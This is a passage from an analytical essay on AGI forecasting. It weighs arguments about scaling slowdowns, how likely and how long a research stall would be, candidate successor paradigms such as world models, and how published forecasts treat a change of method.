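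Byrnes's view implies that progress in language models is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, and that a forecaster should expect little warning. It doesn't imply an early date, since even he puts AGI "probably 5–25 years" away.

### Slower progress as inputs stop growing

Toby Ord expects a gradual slowdown with no particular moment of failure. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion from February 2026, he predicted a slight slowdown that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He estimated that companies could increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that, since GPT-4.5 had shown they could afford a much larger training run. He thought scaling might then be about half as important to progress as it had been, though he doesn't rule out a new method that revives it. He also warned that METR's time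 horizons might keep rising while companies spent more on each answer, because the test doesn't penalize cost.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect a slowdown, unrelated to the quality of the methods. Larger projects take longer to build, and investors unsure of the returns will want to see how one generation of models sells before they pay for the next.

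*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that researchers have already found new things to scale twice and may well do so again. Two successes are weak evidence. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), which gives 75 per cent here if nobody has overlooked a failed attempt.

The reply also argues that progress would stay fast without a new method. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, even if investment stops growing as a share of the economy. But algorithms may not keep improving that fast. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the kind of model used for chip research, in which each advance makes the next one harder, but it measures research effort by computing power alone. In such a model, if research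 compute grows more slowly, algorithmic progress eventually slows in the same proportion.

Suppose algorithms have been improving as fast as research compute has grown, both threefold a year. If research compute then grows only 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic progress also falls to 1.4-fold. Effective compute grows about twofold a year, so a tenfold gain takes 3.4 years. That would be less than half as fast as the reply suggests, but still faster than the doubling every two years that chipmakers kept up for decades.

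The slight slowdown that Ord expected in 2026 had not appeared on the Epoch Capabilities Index by September. His main prediction is about later years, so it has not been tested yet.

### Checking the steps of the extrapolation argument

Alexander's landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. He chose them by looking back from today's language models, so the list leaves out promising ideas that led nowhere. It also leaves out backpropagation and convolutional networks, which AlexNet needed. The most recent entries are closer together partly because they are smaller steps.

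Lindy's law is useful when a forecaster knows only how long something has lasted. Here the forecaster also knows the dates of earlier advances and can use their average rate as a check. If advances arrive at random at an average of r per year, the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − exp(−3r). The table gives the number of advances since 1958, the date it uses for neural networks.

| Estimate | Advances counted | Chance within three years |
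|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law | Only the latest, in 2017 | 25% |
| Average rate since 1958 | 1967, 2010, 2017 | 12% |
| The same, with backpropagation and convolutional networks | 1967, 1986, 1989, 2010, 2017 | 20% |
| Average rate since 2010 | 2017, 2022, 2024 | 43% |

In the last row, chatbots and reasoning models count as advances equal to the transformer, though Alexander does not consider them equal. His 25 per cent is reasonable, but half that or nearly twice that would also be defensible, depending on which advances count.

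Alexander thinks Lindy's law is too cautious because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI itself will soon add to it. He says new ideas may get harder to find, but more people look for them, so the gaps between advances stay about the same. Chip progress roughly followed this pattern while the research effort kept growing. If the gaps are constant, the average rate of advances is a better guide than Lindy's law, which makes a breakthrough less likely each year that none arrives. Under Lindy's law, the chance of a breakthrough in the coming year is 10 per cent in 2026, and it would be 5 per cent in 2036 if none had arrived by then.

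A larger problem is that an advance as big as the transformer may not be the one AGI needs. It might greatly improve robotics or image generation without providing the missing ability. LeCun also thinks AI needs several breakthroughs. If advances arrive at a constant rate that gives a 25 per cent chance of at least one within three years, the chance of at least two in that time is only about 3 per cent.

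Reasoning models are the best support for Alexander's "few months of confusion". OpenAI was already selling o1-preview when newspapers reported disappointing gains from pretraining, so there was no gap. But computer Go seems to have paused for about three years and speech recognition for about seven. Speech recognition is the harder case for Alexander because the successor existed throughout the pause. Researchers had been combining neural networks with statistical systems since around 1990, but they lacked the hardware, data and techniques to make the combination outperform existing systems. AI companies have far more computing power and money than speech researchers had, which should shorten the search if they have a suitable candidate.

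His argument also contains a tension. If companies avoid new paradigms while language models keep improving, nobody will have tested the alternatives at full scale when a stall begins. In practice, companies have worked on new approaches while the old ones were still improving. OpenAI developed its reasoning models while larger pretraining runs were still producing gains.

Alexander's claim that a successor starts where the old method stopped fits successors that build on the old method. Reinforcement learning started at the level of the pretrained models because developers applied it to those models. A separate method usually starts behind. The first jet was slower than the fastest piston aircraft, and neural translation at first scored below the best statistical systems. The rate of progress also often changed after a switch, as it did in DNA sequencing.

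Alexander also anticipates the objection that a new method needs time to mature. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he says that most of that time went into scaling up and that companies now have the computing power ready. This is about half right. GPT-3, from 2020, used roughly 14,000 times as much training compute as the larger of the original transformers from 2017, so scaling explains much of the first three years. The next two and a half years went largely into using human feedback to teach an already large model to follow instructions, which Alexander lists as a separate landmark. A new method could need a similar step, and it might not suit existing chips. But Google was using a transformer in its search engine by 2019, so a new method can be useful well before it becomes famous.

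### Are the alternatives ready?

Several companies, some of them well funded, are working on successors to current methods. AMI Labs is developing world models that can predict the results of actions. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which is betting on reinforcement learning from experience. Outsiders know little about the methods of Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion. That is small by the standards of the field, since Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than 130 times as much on capital projects in 2025.

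World models have made the most visible progress. Transformer describes a robot that used V-JEPA 2, a version of LeCun's design from Meta, to move objects it had never seen before on command. Other world models generate realistic scenes, and developers use them to train self-driving cars. Google DeepMind announced a large project of this kind at the start of 2025. But these systems handle fairly short, specific tasks and don't yet do the wide range of work that language models do. World models could also add to language models instead of replacing them, and would then be more likely to continue the trend from where it stood.

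Proponents of these methods mostly want AI to learn from less experience. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer, while a teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. Nobody has yet shown a system that closes the gap.

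The number of researchers looking for a different approach matters, as well as the funding. Lu, Bao and colleagues argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) that each success in AI draws researchers away from the ideas its successor would need. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each year, they measured how unevenly the papers' main keywords were distributed, using the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient stayed flat until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of the papers grew from 40 to over 55 per cent.

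Lu and colleagues also tracked researchers who switched between AI, computer systems and theory. Of 918,862 switches, 53.81 per cent ended in AI. At most the other 46.19 per cent left AI, so at least 70,000 more switches went into the field than out of it. Lu and colleagues call the researchers most likely to switch "mid-career", but they report a peak at 31.8 on a scale they define as years since first publication, which, taken literally, is late in a career.

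The study's central claim rests on a count of ideas, in which each noun in the papers' titles and abstracts is treated as an idea. A noun counts as established once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that standard. The number of living ideas rose after AlexNet and again after the transformer. Each time it later fell below the ceiling of a fitted S-curve, more steeply the second time. Structural biology went through a similar cycle after two breakthroughs in that field.

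Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) notes that nouns represent ideas only roughly, because researchers can describe new methods in old words and fashionable words can spread without any new method. The data also leave out unpublished work in companies, where much of the search for a successor takes place. Investment and computing power grew during the same years, so Lu and colleagues can't show that the transformer caused the narrowing. They acknowledge that the period since large language models became popular is too short for a firm conclusion.

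They also don't show that concentration delays the next breakthrough. They count three in 14 years (AlexNet, the transformer and large language models), and the gaps between them did not lengthen as research became more concentrated. Still, their results weaken Alexander's argument that more researchers will find a successor sooner. If most of the new researchers work on language models, the number exploring other approaches may have grown much less than the field. The extra people would help most if the successor were close to what they already study.

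### What published forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* includes a change of method. According to a comment under Patel's essay, continual learning in the scenario improves in small steps until early 2027, as models are updated more often. Later that year, automated research produces something more fundamental and more like human learning. In December 2025, the commenter still expected this sequence, though on a slower schedule. If the breakthrough were 5 to 15 years away at the normal pace of research, faster research might shorten the wait to 1 to 3 years.

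That means research about five times as fast. In Benjamin Jones's model of research tasks, machines would have to do about 55 per cent of all research instantly to reach that speed, including the third they already do. Patel finds the idea very implausible for another reason. People have looked for a human-like learning method for most of a century, and he doubts that systems without a child's basic ability to learn will find one. His objection is strongest if finding the method requires a new concept. If it mostly requires thousands of experiments with known ideas, systems that already write code well could speed up the search considerably.

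By contrast, the survey in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI without naming a method, so each expert's answer already includes whatever that person believes about stalls and successors. The definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, 2050 as the median year. This implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The median doesn't show whether the experts expect slow, steady progress or rapid progress with a long interruption.

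### Putting a stall into a forecast

A forecaster can make the assumption about successors explicit by calculating the outcomes with and without a stall. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a seven-year-old trend would bring AI to some target in four more years if it continued. Lindy's law gives a 4/11 chance, or 36 per cent, that the trend stalls before then. Suppose also that there is at most one stall, and that it lasts either six months or 18 years (the median length in AI Impacts' survey of plateaus).

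| Chance that a stall is short | Target on time | Short delay | Long delay | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 33% | 4% | 4.8 years |
| 70% | 64% | 25% | 11% | 6.1 years |
| 50% | 64% | 18% | 18% | 7.4 years |
| 30% | 64% | 11% | 25% | 8.6 years |
| 10% | 64% | 4% | 33% | 9.9 years |

The median wait is four years in every row, so two people could publish the same median date while one gave a long delay a 4 per cent chance and the other gave it 33 per cent. Readers would see that disagreement only if both people also published the late end of their forecasts.

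The chance of a long delay also depends on how likely a stall is. If the chance of a stall is 4 per cent a year, as AI Impacts' survey implied, the chance of one within four years is only 15 per cent, and the chance of a long delay ranges from 1.5 to 14 per cent.

Alexander's argument supports the top row, while LeCun's estimate that an idea takes five to thirty years to change an industry would support the lower ones. The gaps in AI's history fall in between, but they probably make short stalls look too common because they come only from tasks where a successor arrived. The choice of row should also depend on what is missing. A short stall would be more likely if developers could train the missing ability into existing models, as they did with reasoning, than if it required a different network, data from the physical world or new chips, which would make the lower rows more realistic.

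The slowdown that Ord expects would change the median. If progress fell to half its former pace after one year, the target would take seven years instead of four, even without a stall. Byrnes's scenario would mostly affect the long delays, since his range for AGI starts five years out. In that scenario, an 18-year stall could end abruptly at almost any point, and no one could tell from the flat scores beforehand how close the successor was.
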